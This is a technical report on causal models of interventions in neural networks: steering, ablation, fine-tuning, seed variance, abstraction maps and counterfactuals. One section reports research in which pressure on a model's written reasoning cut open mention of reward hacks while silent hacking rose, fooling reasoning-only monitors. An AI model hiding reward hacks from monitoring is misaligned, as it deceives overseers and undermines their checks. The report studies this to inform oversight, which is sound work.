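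*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports an even larger gap. In models trained to reverse or sort short sequences, jointly ablating a group of early components did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating them individually. Searching exhaustively for such groups soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, for example, has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two ablations for each candidate head, but it requires knowing in advance which main components to remove.

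## Fine-tuning: weights, training data and separate models

Steering and ablation don't change a model's weights, so a causal space for them needs no coordinate for the weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the modeller can represent that change in three ways: make the weights a coordinate and set them to new values, include the training run and intervene on its data, or give the base model and the tuned model separate causal spaces. This report derives the encodings and small worked examples below from the published definitions; they are not taken from the literature.

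### Weights as a coordinate

Let the toy network's output be 1 with probability sigmoid(aH), where a is a weight that has been 1 so far. The causal space now has four coordinates, W, X, H and Y, where W is the value of the weight. Under the observational measure P, W equals 1 with probability 1.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weight to 2. Then U = {W}, and Q puts all its probability on 2. Equation 1 gives

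P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × sigmoid(2) + 0.1 × sigmoid(−2) ≈ 0.805,

compared with 0.685 before. U doesn't need to include the prompt, because the prompt does not cause the weight. Setting the prompt to 0 or 1 afterwards gives 0.119 or 0.881, so it still influences the output. Fine-tuning is therefore a hard intervention on the weights but a soft one on the mechanism of the output, which changes from sigmoid(H) to sigmoid(2H).

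The kernels for W must cover every possible weight, including values that no training run would reach, such as −50. Anyone with the weight file can find these kernels by changing the weight and running the model. Ordinary runs contain no information about them because the weight is always 1.

With this encoding, we can combine fine-tuning with other changes. For example, adding 0.708 to the tuned network's activation raises the probability of Y = 1 to 0.907. We could also give each layer's weights their own coordinate and ask what happens if only one layer gets its tuned values. But we can't use the encoding to predict the result of training, because Q has to contain the tuned weights, and we have to run the training to find them.

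### Tuning and steering with the same average

Adding 0.708 to the base network's activation also makes Y = 1 with probability 0.805, so on average it has the same effect as tuning.

| Probability that Y = 1 | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Usual mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.685 |
| Tuned, a = 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| Steered by 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.847 | 0.805 |

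On prompt 0 the two changes work in opposite directions. Tuning makes each prompt's more likely output even more likely, while steering makes output 1 more likely on both prompts. The averages agree only because 90% of prompts are 1. If half the prompts were 1, tuning would leave the average at 0.5 and steering would raise it to 0.637. Gupta and colleagues' steered and fine-tuned models differed in a similar way, with comparable caving rates but very different accuracy on uncued questions.

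*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this difference for a single layer. The layer computes Mh + b from an activation h, where M is a matrix of weights and b a fixed vector called the bias. Changing both gives

(M + ΔM)h + (b + Δb) = Mh + b + (ΔM h + Δb).

Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer changes M and b, and steering changes only b. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, changes only M, by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 contain about 65,500 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The term ΔM h depends on the activation, and therefore on the prompt, while Δb is the same for every prompt. In the toy network, tuning adds H to the score inside the sigmoid, where H is 1 for prompt 1 and −1 for prompt 0, whereas steering adds 0.708 for both prompts.

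A shift equal to H would therefore reproduce the tuning exactly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes a more general equivalence between weight updates and activation shifts, but only to first order, so it may fail for large changes. First-order estimates are already poor for the toy network's move from 1 to 2, giving a change in probability of 0.197 for each prompt when the actual change is 0.150.

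The equivalence still led to an effective steering method. Trained shifts to the output of each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% of the parameters trained. Training weights and shifts together did better than training either alone. But the evaluation mainly reports accuracy and does not study side effects comprehensively. Accuracy is an average over prompts, so it can hide opposite changes like those on prompt 0.

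Ostermann and colleagues use published results to rate the methods on other criteria. They rate steering as more specific than full fine-tuning, which reliably improves the target task but can damage other abilities. Full fine-tuning is also hard to reverse. A LoRA update is easy to remove, but several updates may not combine well.

### Training as a process in time

Predicting the effect a different dataset would have had requires a causal space that includes training. Its coordinates are the dataset D, the weights after each training step, and the prompt, activation and output of the finished network. Park and colleagues say that a causal mechanism respects time if later coordinates have no causal effect on earlier ones. Training has this property, since overwriting the final weights changes neither the data nor the earlier weights.

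We can train the toy network on pairs of a prompt and an output. Let s be the share of pairs in which the two are equal. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weight in the direction that makes the examples more probable, gives

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + s − sigmoid(aₜ)

for a step size of 1. The weight stops moving when sigmoid(a) = s. A dataset with s = 0.731 keeps it at 1. If someone intervenes on D and raises s to 0.881, the weight reaches 1.150 after one step, 1.524 after five and 1.750 after ten, and it approaches 2. Here U = {D}, and the causal kernel for D describes how the weights respond.

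That response can differ from what the trainer wanted. Suppose the trainer wants more 1s and supplies examples in which the output is always 1, with the usual mix of prompts. Prompt and output are equal in 90% of these examples, so the weight settles at 2.197, where the sigmoid is 0.9. On average the output is now 1 with probability 0.82. But on prompt 0 the probability of a 1 falls from 0.269 to 0.1, even though every training example with prompt 0 had the output 1. The network has only one weight, so it can't learn to output 1 on both prompts, and the weight ends up fitting the more common one.

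This encoding also covers interventions in the middle of training. If someone sets the weight to 2 and then continues training on data with s = 0.731, the weight drifts back to 1. The change has an active effect on the network at first, but this fades with further training.

Researchers can also leave out whole training stages. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a Gemini model that had only been through pretraining and applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Most of the model's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from these two stages and not from others such as reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The team did not expect this result and does not claim that it applies to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

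### Intervening on a training corpus

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) intervene directly on training data to find out how many examples of a task a language model needs to learn it. Tasks overlap in ordinary text, so they use artificial languages. Each language comes from a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves between states at random and writes a symbol with each move. A single state, symbol or move counts as a task.

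Their causal graph has four variables. The automaton produces the dataset, the dataset produces the trained model, and the model's performance depends on both the trained model and the automaton. A property such as "the dataset contains the symbol exactly 50 times" is an event. Selecting datasets with this property overrepresents automata that tend to produce such datasets. An intervention gives every automaton a dataset with the property, which keeps the original mix of automata.

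The difference can reverse a conclusion. As an invented example, suppose half the languages are easy and half are hard, and that 80% of the easy ones but 20% of the hard ones produce few examples of the task.

| Model's error | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy languages | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hard languages | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average after selecting datasets | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Average after intervening | 0.30 | 0.225 |

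More examples help with both kinds of language, but among selected datasets they seem to do harm.

To make these datasets, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues replace each probability in the automaton with a list whose entries correspond to 0, 1, 2 or more occurrences of the target. For example, if each move writes the target with probability 0.3, the list for one move is (0.7, 0.3). Combining two moves gives (0.49, 0.42, 0.09), the probabilities of zero, one and two occurrences. Their algorithm uses these lists to draw a count for each string, then draws a string with that count. Drawing corpora at random and discarding the wrong ones would usually take far too long.

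Three experiments used transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time. The experiments measured performance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the automaton and the model, restricted to the relevant task.

- The first used one small automaton with 200 settings of its probabilities, 80 of which also received interventions. For each setting, they drew 500 strings and trained ten networks of each type. One task was parity, which requires keeping track of whether a count is odd or even. As parity examples became more common, the LSTMs' divergence fell to about a tenth of the transformers'.
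- The second used 952 random automata with 50 states and ten symbols, with interventions on 97 of them. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues intervened on how often a symbol occurred, the divergence fell as the count rose. Without intervention, it first rose, peaked near 250 occurrences and then fell, because the automata that seldom produced the symbol were easier to learn.
- The third kept the structure of one 40-state automaton and varied only its probabilities. At some states with few occurrences, the results with and without intervention still differed by a factor of about ten or more.

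The networks were small and trained from scratch, with only one size of each type. The method also requires properties that can be counted exactly, but ordinary text would need approximate labels.

In an appendix, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues define each arrow of their graph as a Markov kernel. This is useful for the arrow from data to weights, since weights are real numbers and an exact set of weights can have probability zero. Their graph fits into a causal space, but U = {D} is not enough for this intervention because the new dataset still has to come from the same automaton. As with steering, U must also contain the former cause, here the automaton. Q must pair each automaton with suitable datasets, and L must keep the link between them. The intervention is soft for the dataset as a whole, although it fixes the count.

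### Changing the training signal

An intervention can also keep the same training examples but change which behaviour is rewarded. For instance, applying the training signal to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers can affect how openly the model discusses reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from one training run, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Open discussion of hacking, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But solution features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

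During this run, the model became less likely to mention a hack in its reasoning and more likely to hack without mentioning it. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less.

The share of silent hacks is a conditional probability given that the model hacks, and training also changed how often the model hacks. If hacks became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, then silent hacks became about four times as common and openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. This estimate is rough because the features and terms are imperfect measures of the hacks.

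These figures compare the start of training with the end, so training in general, rather than the pressure on the reasoning, could have caused the drop in mentions of hacking. As a control, Google did a comparable run in which the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A causal space can represent the effect of a changed signal on the probability of silent hacking, but it doesn't divide that effect among several pressures acting at once.

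### Two models as two causal spaces

A researcher who has only the two finished models can give each its own causal space, with coordinates X, H and Y but no weights or training data. Fine-tuning is then no longer an intervention inside a causal space, and the researcher instead compares the kernels of the two spaces. This works even if a company keeps the weights secret, as long as the researcher can send prompts to both models.

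The comparison should use the kernels for the prompt, K_X, rather than the observational measures. With the original mix of prompts, tuning the toy network raises the probability that it outputs 1 from 0.685 to 0.805. But if the tuned network attracted different users, and only half of their prompts were 1, it would output 1 half the time, and tuning would seem to have made 1 less likely.

Comparing activations also assumes that H means the same in both networks. Two ways of tuning the toy network give the same output probabilities for every prompt. One changes the weight to 2 and leaves the activation at 2X − 1. The other leaves the weight at 1 and doubles the activation to 4X − 2. But setting H to 1 makes the probability that Y = 1 0.881 in the first network and 0.731 in the second. Adding 0.708 to the activation for prompt 0 makes it 0.358 in the first and 0.216 in the second. To decide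 whether these differences matter, we need a map between the two causal spaces that matches their activations.

Comparing two separate spaces also cannot show why the models differ. If the company changed the system prompt along with the weights, the comparison measures the combined effect.

| Encoding | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as a coordinate | What does the model do with these weights, alone or combined with other changes? | The tuned weights, and kernels for weights that no training run produced |
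| Training as a process | What would other data or another training signal have produced? | A model of training, or the means to repeat it |
| Two causal spaces | How do these two models differ? | Matching coordinates, and no other changes if we want to attribute the difference to tuning |

### One tuned model is one draw

So far, Q has put all its probability on one tuned weight. Real training involves random choices, which a number called the seed controls. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists two ways the seed affects fine-tuning, through the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters.

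Even in the toy network, the order of the training examples alone can change the final weight. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the network trains on two examples, one at a time, with a step size of 1. The prompt and output are equal in one example and different in the other. The weight ends at 0.488 if the equal pair comes first and at 0.702 if it comes second.

The same data and settings therefore produce a distribution of weights, and this distribution is the Q that describes the procedure. In the encoding with training data, the kernel from data to weights includes this randomness. A single tuned model is one draw from the distribution, so we can learn more about that model by sampling more of its output, but not how much another run would differ.

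The average over Q also differs from the result for the average weight. If a procedure gives a weight of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the average weight is 2, and a network with that weight gives Y = 1 with probability 0.805. The average probability across the three networks is 0.784. None of the three has to behave like this average, and every user of a released model gets the same randomly drawn weight.

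*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Every run made the model more harmful than the base model, so the direction of the effect was more certain than its size.

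The random seed can affect results more than the change under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one LoRA fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across the runs, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

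The same three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and their average reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the rate at which they failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. One run may therefore be enough to study some events but not others.

Seeds also affect pretraining unevenly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the predictions converged sharply and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Predictions differed less for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

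An effect can also be large compared with the variation between runs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested whether models learn to avoid a construction through repeated exposure to an alternative. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 in four conditions, with five seeds in each. The mean change in their preference score was 0.73 when this evidence was amplified, −0.43 when it was attenuated, −0.29 when it was reversed and 0.03 in the control, with standard deviations of at most 0.07. The predicted direction held for every seed.

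A researcher with a limited budget may gain more precision by training more models than by sampling more outputs from one. Suppose an event has a probability of about 0.8, and this probability varies across tuned models with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 outputs from one model gives an estimate of the tuning procedure's average with a standard error of about 4.6 points. Sampling 10,000 outputs from that model lowers the error only to 4.4 points, while sampling 1,000 from each of five models lowers it to about 2.0.

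The researcher must also report the quantity the claim is about. In their first experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained ten networks of each type per setting and kept the one with the lowest overall divergence, so that variation between runs would not distort the comparison of LSTMs with transformers. This measures the best of ten runs. Someone who can train only one network should expect a worse result, and needs the average and spread of the results over Q instead.

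## From activations to concepts: abstraction maps and events

The two tuned toy networks gave the same outputs for every prompt, but an activation of 1 meant something different in each. Claims about a model's internals are usually about what activations mean, for example that an activation represents a sentence's subject as plural, while interventions act on numbers. One way to connect the meanings to the numbers is to map the detailed model to a simpler one whose variables are concepts. The other is to keep the detailed model and treat each concept as an event.

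### A map between two causal spaces

Buchholz and colleagues define a causal transformation from a detailed causal space, with measure P and kernels K, to a second one, with measure P′ and kernels K′. The transformation consists of a function ρ and a Markov kernel κ. The function ρ assigns each detailed coordinate to a coordinate of the second space, so it can assign two neurons to one concept. The kernel κ maps each detailed outcome to a distribution over outcomes of the second space. The value of a concept may depend only on the coordinates that ρ assigns to it.

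The transformation must meet two conditions:

- Distributional consistency: ∫ P(dω) κ(ω, A) = P′(A).
- Interventional consistency: ∫ K_{ρ⁻¹(S)}(ω, dω′) κ(ω′, A) = ∫ κ(ω, dω′) K′_S(ω′, A).

Here S is a set of concepts and ρ⁻¹(S) contains all the detailed coordinates that ρ maps to them. Under the first condition, translating ordinary runs gives the ordinary distribution of the second space. Under the second condition, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the matching intervention. The second condition must hold for every outcome ω, including activations that no prompt produces.

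If κ is an ordinary function f, the second condition becomes K_{ρ⁻¹(S)}(ω, f⁻¹(A)) = K′_S(f(ω), A), where f⁻¹(A) is the set of outcomes that f sends into A. Two settings of the neurons with the same concept value must have the same effect on every other concept. Buchholz and colleagues call this requirement quite restrictive. In their example, X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables, Y₁ is 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and Y₂ is X₂ plus noise. Merging the causes into X₁ + X₂ and the effects into Y₁ + 2Y₂ works, because raising either cause by 1 raises the merged effect by 3. Merging the effects into Y₁ + Y₂ fails, because raising X₁ by 1 raises the sum by 3, while raising X₂ by 1 raises it by only 2.

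If f also reaches every value of the second space and ρ reaches every coordinate, Buchholz and colleagues call the transformation a perfect abstraction. At most one causal space can then fit a given map, so a researcher who has chosen the map cannot also choose the kernels. Buchholz and colleagues also prove that an active effect between two concepts implies an active effect between the neurons mapped to them. The converse does not hold, because a map that sends every activation to the same value hides every effect.

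The definition has a drawback for trained models, because ρ sends each neuron to only one concept. In the ablation example, the rotated coordinates a and b each depended on both neurons, so no causal transformation maps the neurons to a and b as separate concepts. Buchholz and colleagues exclude such maps because setting one neuron would have no clear meaning in the new coordinates. A researcher who studies directions must therefore first build the detailed causal space in rotated coordinates.

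### Two neurons, one concept

This example applies the definitions to the toy network and is not from the literature. Suppose the network's activation consists of two neurons, H₁ and H₂. Each equals X − ½, and the output Y is 1 with probability sigmoid(H₁ + H₂). Let the concept be the sum, C = H₁ + H₂. In ordinary runs C = 2X − 1, so the simpler model is the original toy network with C in place of H. The map is consistent because the output depends on the neurons only through their sum. For example, setting them to (1, 0), (½, ½) or (0, 1) makes Y = 1 with the same probability, 0.731.

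Buchholz and colleagues also prove that some interventions carry over to the simpler model along a perfect abstraction. The intervention set U must contain all the neurons behind each concept it touches. When someone later sets those neurons, the internal mechanism L may depend on their values only through the concept. Translating Q and L then gives the matching intervention on concepts, and the map stays consistent. The published lemma requires the condition on L to hold for every event about the neurons. No intervention on merged neurons can meet that requirement, because the kernels record the exact values that someone set, but the result needs the condition only for events about concepts.

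Steering meets this condition. Adding 2 to H₁ requires U = {X, H₁, H₂} and an L that keeps the link from prompt to neurons. This intervention translates to C := 2X + 1, the toy network steered by 2. Adding 2 to H₂, or 1 to each neuron, has the same translation.

Now suppose fine-tuning changes the output's mechanism to sigmoid(2H₁). The two neurons are equal in every ordinary run, so the output probabilities stay the same for every prompt, but the results of steering change.

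| Change to the neurons | Change to C | P(Y = 1) before tuning | P(Y = 1) after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Add 2 to H₁ | Add 2 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| Add 1 to each | Add 2 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Add 2 to H₂ | Add 2 | 0.930 | 0.685 |

After tuning, "add 2 to C" no longer has a single effect. The tuning is a soft intervention on the mechanism of Y, so U must contain Y and everything upstream of it. When the neurons are set to h₁ and h₂, L assigns Y = 1 the probability sigmoid(2h₁), which is not a function of h₁ + h₂, so the condition fails and the map is no longer consistent. Defining the concept as 2H₁ would restore consistency. Researchers who checked a map before fine-tuning may therefore need to check it again afterwards, even if the model's answers have not changed.

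### Copying activations and steering them

Interpretability researchers mostly use causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues formulate for deterministic models. One map, τ, translates the values of all variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions, including changes that transform a mechanism. The simpler model M* is an exact transformation of the detailed model M if

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

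for every intervention I on which ω is defined, where Solve gives the values of all variables once the model has run.

In the special case called constructive abstraction, each concept has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two neurons. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The map merges them into the concept "the inputs are equal", which is true when the neurons have the same value.

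An exact match is rare in practice, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It measures the distance between the two sides of the equation and summarises it over a chosen distribution of interventions. Researchers often choose interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

That choice can hide the failure in the two-neuron example. Copying both neurons' values from another prompt always gives (½, ½) or (−½, −½). For these pairs H₁ + H₂ equals 2H₁, so the tuned network passes every such test of C, but it fails when someone steers only one neuron.

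For steering, Geiger and colleagues therefore define ω on the steering interventions themselves. If an activation is the same for every input, copying it between runs has no effect, but adding to it, as steering does, may have one. They argue that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but will not show how the network reasons.

A causal transformation has no separate ω, because ρ already determines which interventions correspond. Buchholz and colleagues count this as an advantage over exact transformations, but it also makes the definition less flexible. The tuned network has no valid map to C, even for a researcher who only copies activations. Geiger and colleagues, however, allow maps that are undefined for some values, and such a map could leave out the problematic pairs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives many notions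 of abstraction from a single definition, in a setting that includes random maps.

### Concepts as events

Park and Zhou don't need an abstraction map, because the kernels of the original causal space already assign probabilities to events such as "the text is about politics". A researcher doesn't have to build a second model or check that it is consistent with the first.

A concept can also be a cause. An event B has no active effect on A if, for every outcome in B, setting U to its values in that outcome leaves the probability of A unchanged. In the tuned two-neuron network, let B be the event that the neurons sum to 1. Setting them to (1, 0), (½, ½) or (0, 1) makes Y = 1 with probability 0.881, 0.731 or 0.5 respectively. B is still a valid event even though the map to C fails here. To get a single figure for B's effect, the researcher must choose a distribution Q over the pairs in B, just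 as they must choose one over the many ways of telling a model that a patient is a woman.

A classifier often decides which texts belong to an event, and the texts it accepts form a slightly different event. Suppose a prompt raises the true probability of progressive text from 0.10 to 0.95. If the classifier recognises 90% of progressive texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, the measured probability rises from 0.135 to 0.858, so the measured effect is 0.72 instead of 0.85. The intervention may also change the classifier's error rates. If steering produces odd texts that the classifier wrongly accepts more often, a study can find an effect where there is none.

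Output events also don't show how the model represents a concept internally. Tuning the two-neuron network changes which neurons the output depends on, but it doesn't change the probability of any event about prompts and outputs. Events about activations can distinguish the tuned network from the original, but the researcher then has to specify which activations count as "the model represents this text as political", which a map was supposed to determine.

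### Matching any network to any algorithm

If researchers can use any map from activations to concepts, they can find almost any concept in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for distributed alignment search, a common method for finding concepts. The method applies an invertible function φ to a layer's activations, copies some of the resulting coordinates from one run to another, and then applies the inverse of φ. It trains φ so that the network's output after copying matches the output of a proposed algorithm after the corresponding change. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test cases in which the two outputs match. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or similar linear maps.

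Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, some φ gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps.
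- The network solves the task.

Copying coordinates typically creates combinations that no input produces, and an unrestricted φ can map each of these to an activation that produces the required output. Causal spaces require maps to be measurable, but this does little to prevent the problem, because a measurable invertible function can still rearrange activations in extremely irregular ways.

The experiments went beyond the theorem, since they included networks that could not solve the task. In one task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to determine whether the inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the score for two of the three proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. With flexible maps, their score was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network. The score for the third algorithm, which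 first copies one input exactly, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that φ was too small for this algorithm.

The other main task was name completion, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

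One reply is that a map should also work on new data. The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested φ on different sets of names, the score was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also tie computational explanation to generalisation and prediction, and warn that looser maps may admit too many claims about representation. But new data helps only if it differs enough from the training data, since the flexible maps did generalise to new sentences when the training and test sets shared names.

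Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this result suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps would also miss concepts that are represented non-linearly, and some concepts may be.

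### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find concepts a model does not use. The following example is based on their thought experiment, with invented numbers. A neuron g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. A second activation, n, makes the next verb plural when it is positive. All subjects are singular, with n = −0.5.

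A researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a sentence about a woman, with (g, n) = (1, −0.5), into a sentence about a man, with (−1, −0.5). The result is (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The copying created this link between gender and the verb, but it makes the model seem to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join two such directions, even if they are at right angles, provided the activations are separated clearly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. In experiments with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a subspace in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

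They also looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a plausible internal variable proposed in an interpretability benchmark. Using their map, they found two dimensions that could change the tens digit as the algorithm predicted. But removing them lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that addition does not depend on them, although self-repair could hide some of the damage.

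Distributional consistency requires the simpler model to reproduce ordinary runs too. This would exclude the gender example, because in ordinary runs the verb after a singular feminine subject is singular. It would not exclude the carried 1, because the proposed algorithm gives the right sums. Tests of the map must therefore include ablation as well as copying.

An earlier form of this criticism concerned interventions that use directions ignored by later layers. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, defenders of these interventions replied that a real representation may lie partly along such a direction, so using one does not prove a mistake. They answer that their own objection is different because the map joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, whether or not later layers ignore one of them.

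### Declaring answers instead of an algorithm

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, combine a linear map with events in the output. They point out that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's answers, not its internal steps. In their method, the researcher therefore supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how copying activations should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four option labels, and the rule is that the answer moves to the position of the other question's answer. The method then learns a small subspace of activations in which copying produces this change.

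Each listed answer is an event, and the method mostly uses probabilities conditional on the model giving one of the listed answers. If the model assigns probability 0.70 to one answer and 0.05 to each of the other three, the four answers have a total probability of 0.85, and the first has a conditional probability of 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82.

The method can also steer towards a requested answer without copying from another question. The added vector depends on the gap between the requested and current probabilities, and is zero if they already agree. Like ordinary steering, this is a soft intervention. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the method produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time on new multiple-choice questions, but only 63.7% of the time for the carried 1 in addition.

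The training target affects which concept the subspace represents. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's own answer probabilities and another on the correct answers to science questions. They then copied the activations in each subspace from questions the model had answered wrongly into other questions. The wrong answer carried over in 85.9% of cases with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. The first subspace is closer to representing "the option the model favours", which is the better target for studying the model rather than the task.

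One test used digits as new labels. Copying from digit-labelled questions into questions with the original labels changed the answer as intended in 92.4% to 95.8% of cases. Copying into digit-labelled questions did so in only 45.3% to 49.3% of cases, although the model answered 95.0% of those questions correctly. The model therefore doesn't rely on this subspace alone when answering digit-labelled questions.

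Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, citing the objection to unrestricted maps. They acknowledge that more than one subspace may satisfy the same rule, and that a subspace can change the answer through a mechanism unrelated to the concept. Their method also requires a clear list of answers, which may be hard to write for an abstract concept such as honesty.

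## Whether a particular answer would have been different

The experiments described so far mostly measure how often a model gives some answer. People also ask about single answers, such as whether steering would have corrected an answer that a model got wrong yesterday. This question is a counterfactual because it concerns a change that nobody made to a run that has already happened. Knowing that steering raises the rate of right answers does not settle it, and neither do the kernels of a causal space.

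### Three answers from the same kernels

Suppose the toy network is given the prompt X = 1 and the right answer is 1. The activation is 1 without steering and 3 with it, so the probability of a right answer is 0.731 without steering and 0.953 with it. If a run without steering gave 0, how likely is it that steering would have made the output 1? The calculations for this and the other small examples below follow from the published definitions but do not appear in the literature.

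The network outputs 1 when a random threshold, spread evenly between 0 and 1, falls below sigmoid(H). Suppose it has two such thresholds, N₁ for activations up to 2 and N₂ for larger ones. The ordinary run then uses N₁ and the steered run uses N₂. The two thresholds could be related in several ways:

- If N₂ = N₁, the output 0 means that the threshold was at least 0.7311. Steering would have given 1 if it was also below 0.9526, which has probability (0.9526 − 0.7311) / (1 − 0.7311) ≈ 0.824.
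- If N₂ is independent of N₁, the ordinary output carries no information about the steered one, and the probability is 0.953.
- If N₂ = 1 − N₁, then N₂ was at most 0.269, and steering would certainly have given 1.

All three versions have the same causal space. In any single run the activation has one value h, so the network uses only one threshold. That threshold is uniformly distributed and does not depend on the prompt or the activation, so Y = 1 has probability sigmoid(h) in every version. Because the eight kernels describe single runs, they are the same in all three versions. Equations 1 and 2 use only Q, L and these kernels, so they also give the same result for every intervention in each version. No number of separate runs with and without steering can distinguish the versions.

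The versions differ in how they pair the ordinary output with the steered one:

| Pairing | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 | Chance that steering would have corrected a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 0.047 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Independent | 0.013 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.684 | 1 |

Every row has the same net gain in right answers, 0.222. Steering never turns a right answer wrong in the first row, but it does so in 4.7% of all runs in the last row.

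The kernels do narrow the possibilities. The steered network outputs 0 in only 4.7% of runs. Even if all of these runs would also have failed without steering, they would make up only 17.6% of the ordinary failures. The probability that steering would have corrected a given failure is therefore between 0.824 and 1, and this range requires no assumptions about the noise. In other cases the range is useless. If an output has probability 0.5 both before and after a change, the kernels are the same whether the change alters no answers or reverses all of them.

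### Two worlds in one space

*Counterfactual Spaces* (January 2026) puts the actual and the hypothetical world into one probability space, where each outcome is a pair with one part for each world. For a fair coin flipped once in each world, the four pairs could each have probability 0.25, or heads–heads and tails–tails could each have probability 0.5. The coin is fair in both worlds either way, but one flip determines the other only in the second case. In an intermediate example, 10% of patients die in each world and 9% die in both, so a patient who actually died would also have died in the hypothetical world with probability 0.9.

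Adding interventions gives a counterfactual causal space. This is a causal space whose coordinates are divided between the two worlds, and it must satisfy one axiom beyond the usual two. If A is an event about one world and W contains that world's coordinates, then

K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∩W}(ω, A)

for every set S. In other words, setting something in one world cannot change the probabilities in the other. The axiom does not restrict events about both worlds at once, such as "the ordinary output is 0 and the steered output is 1". The kernels' values for these events record how the worlds are related after an intervention.

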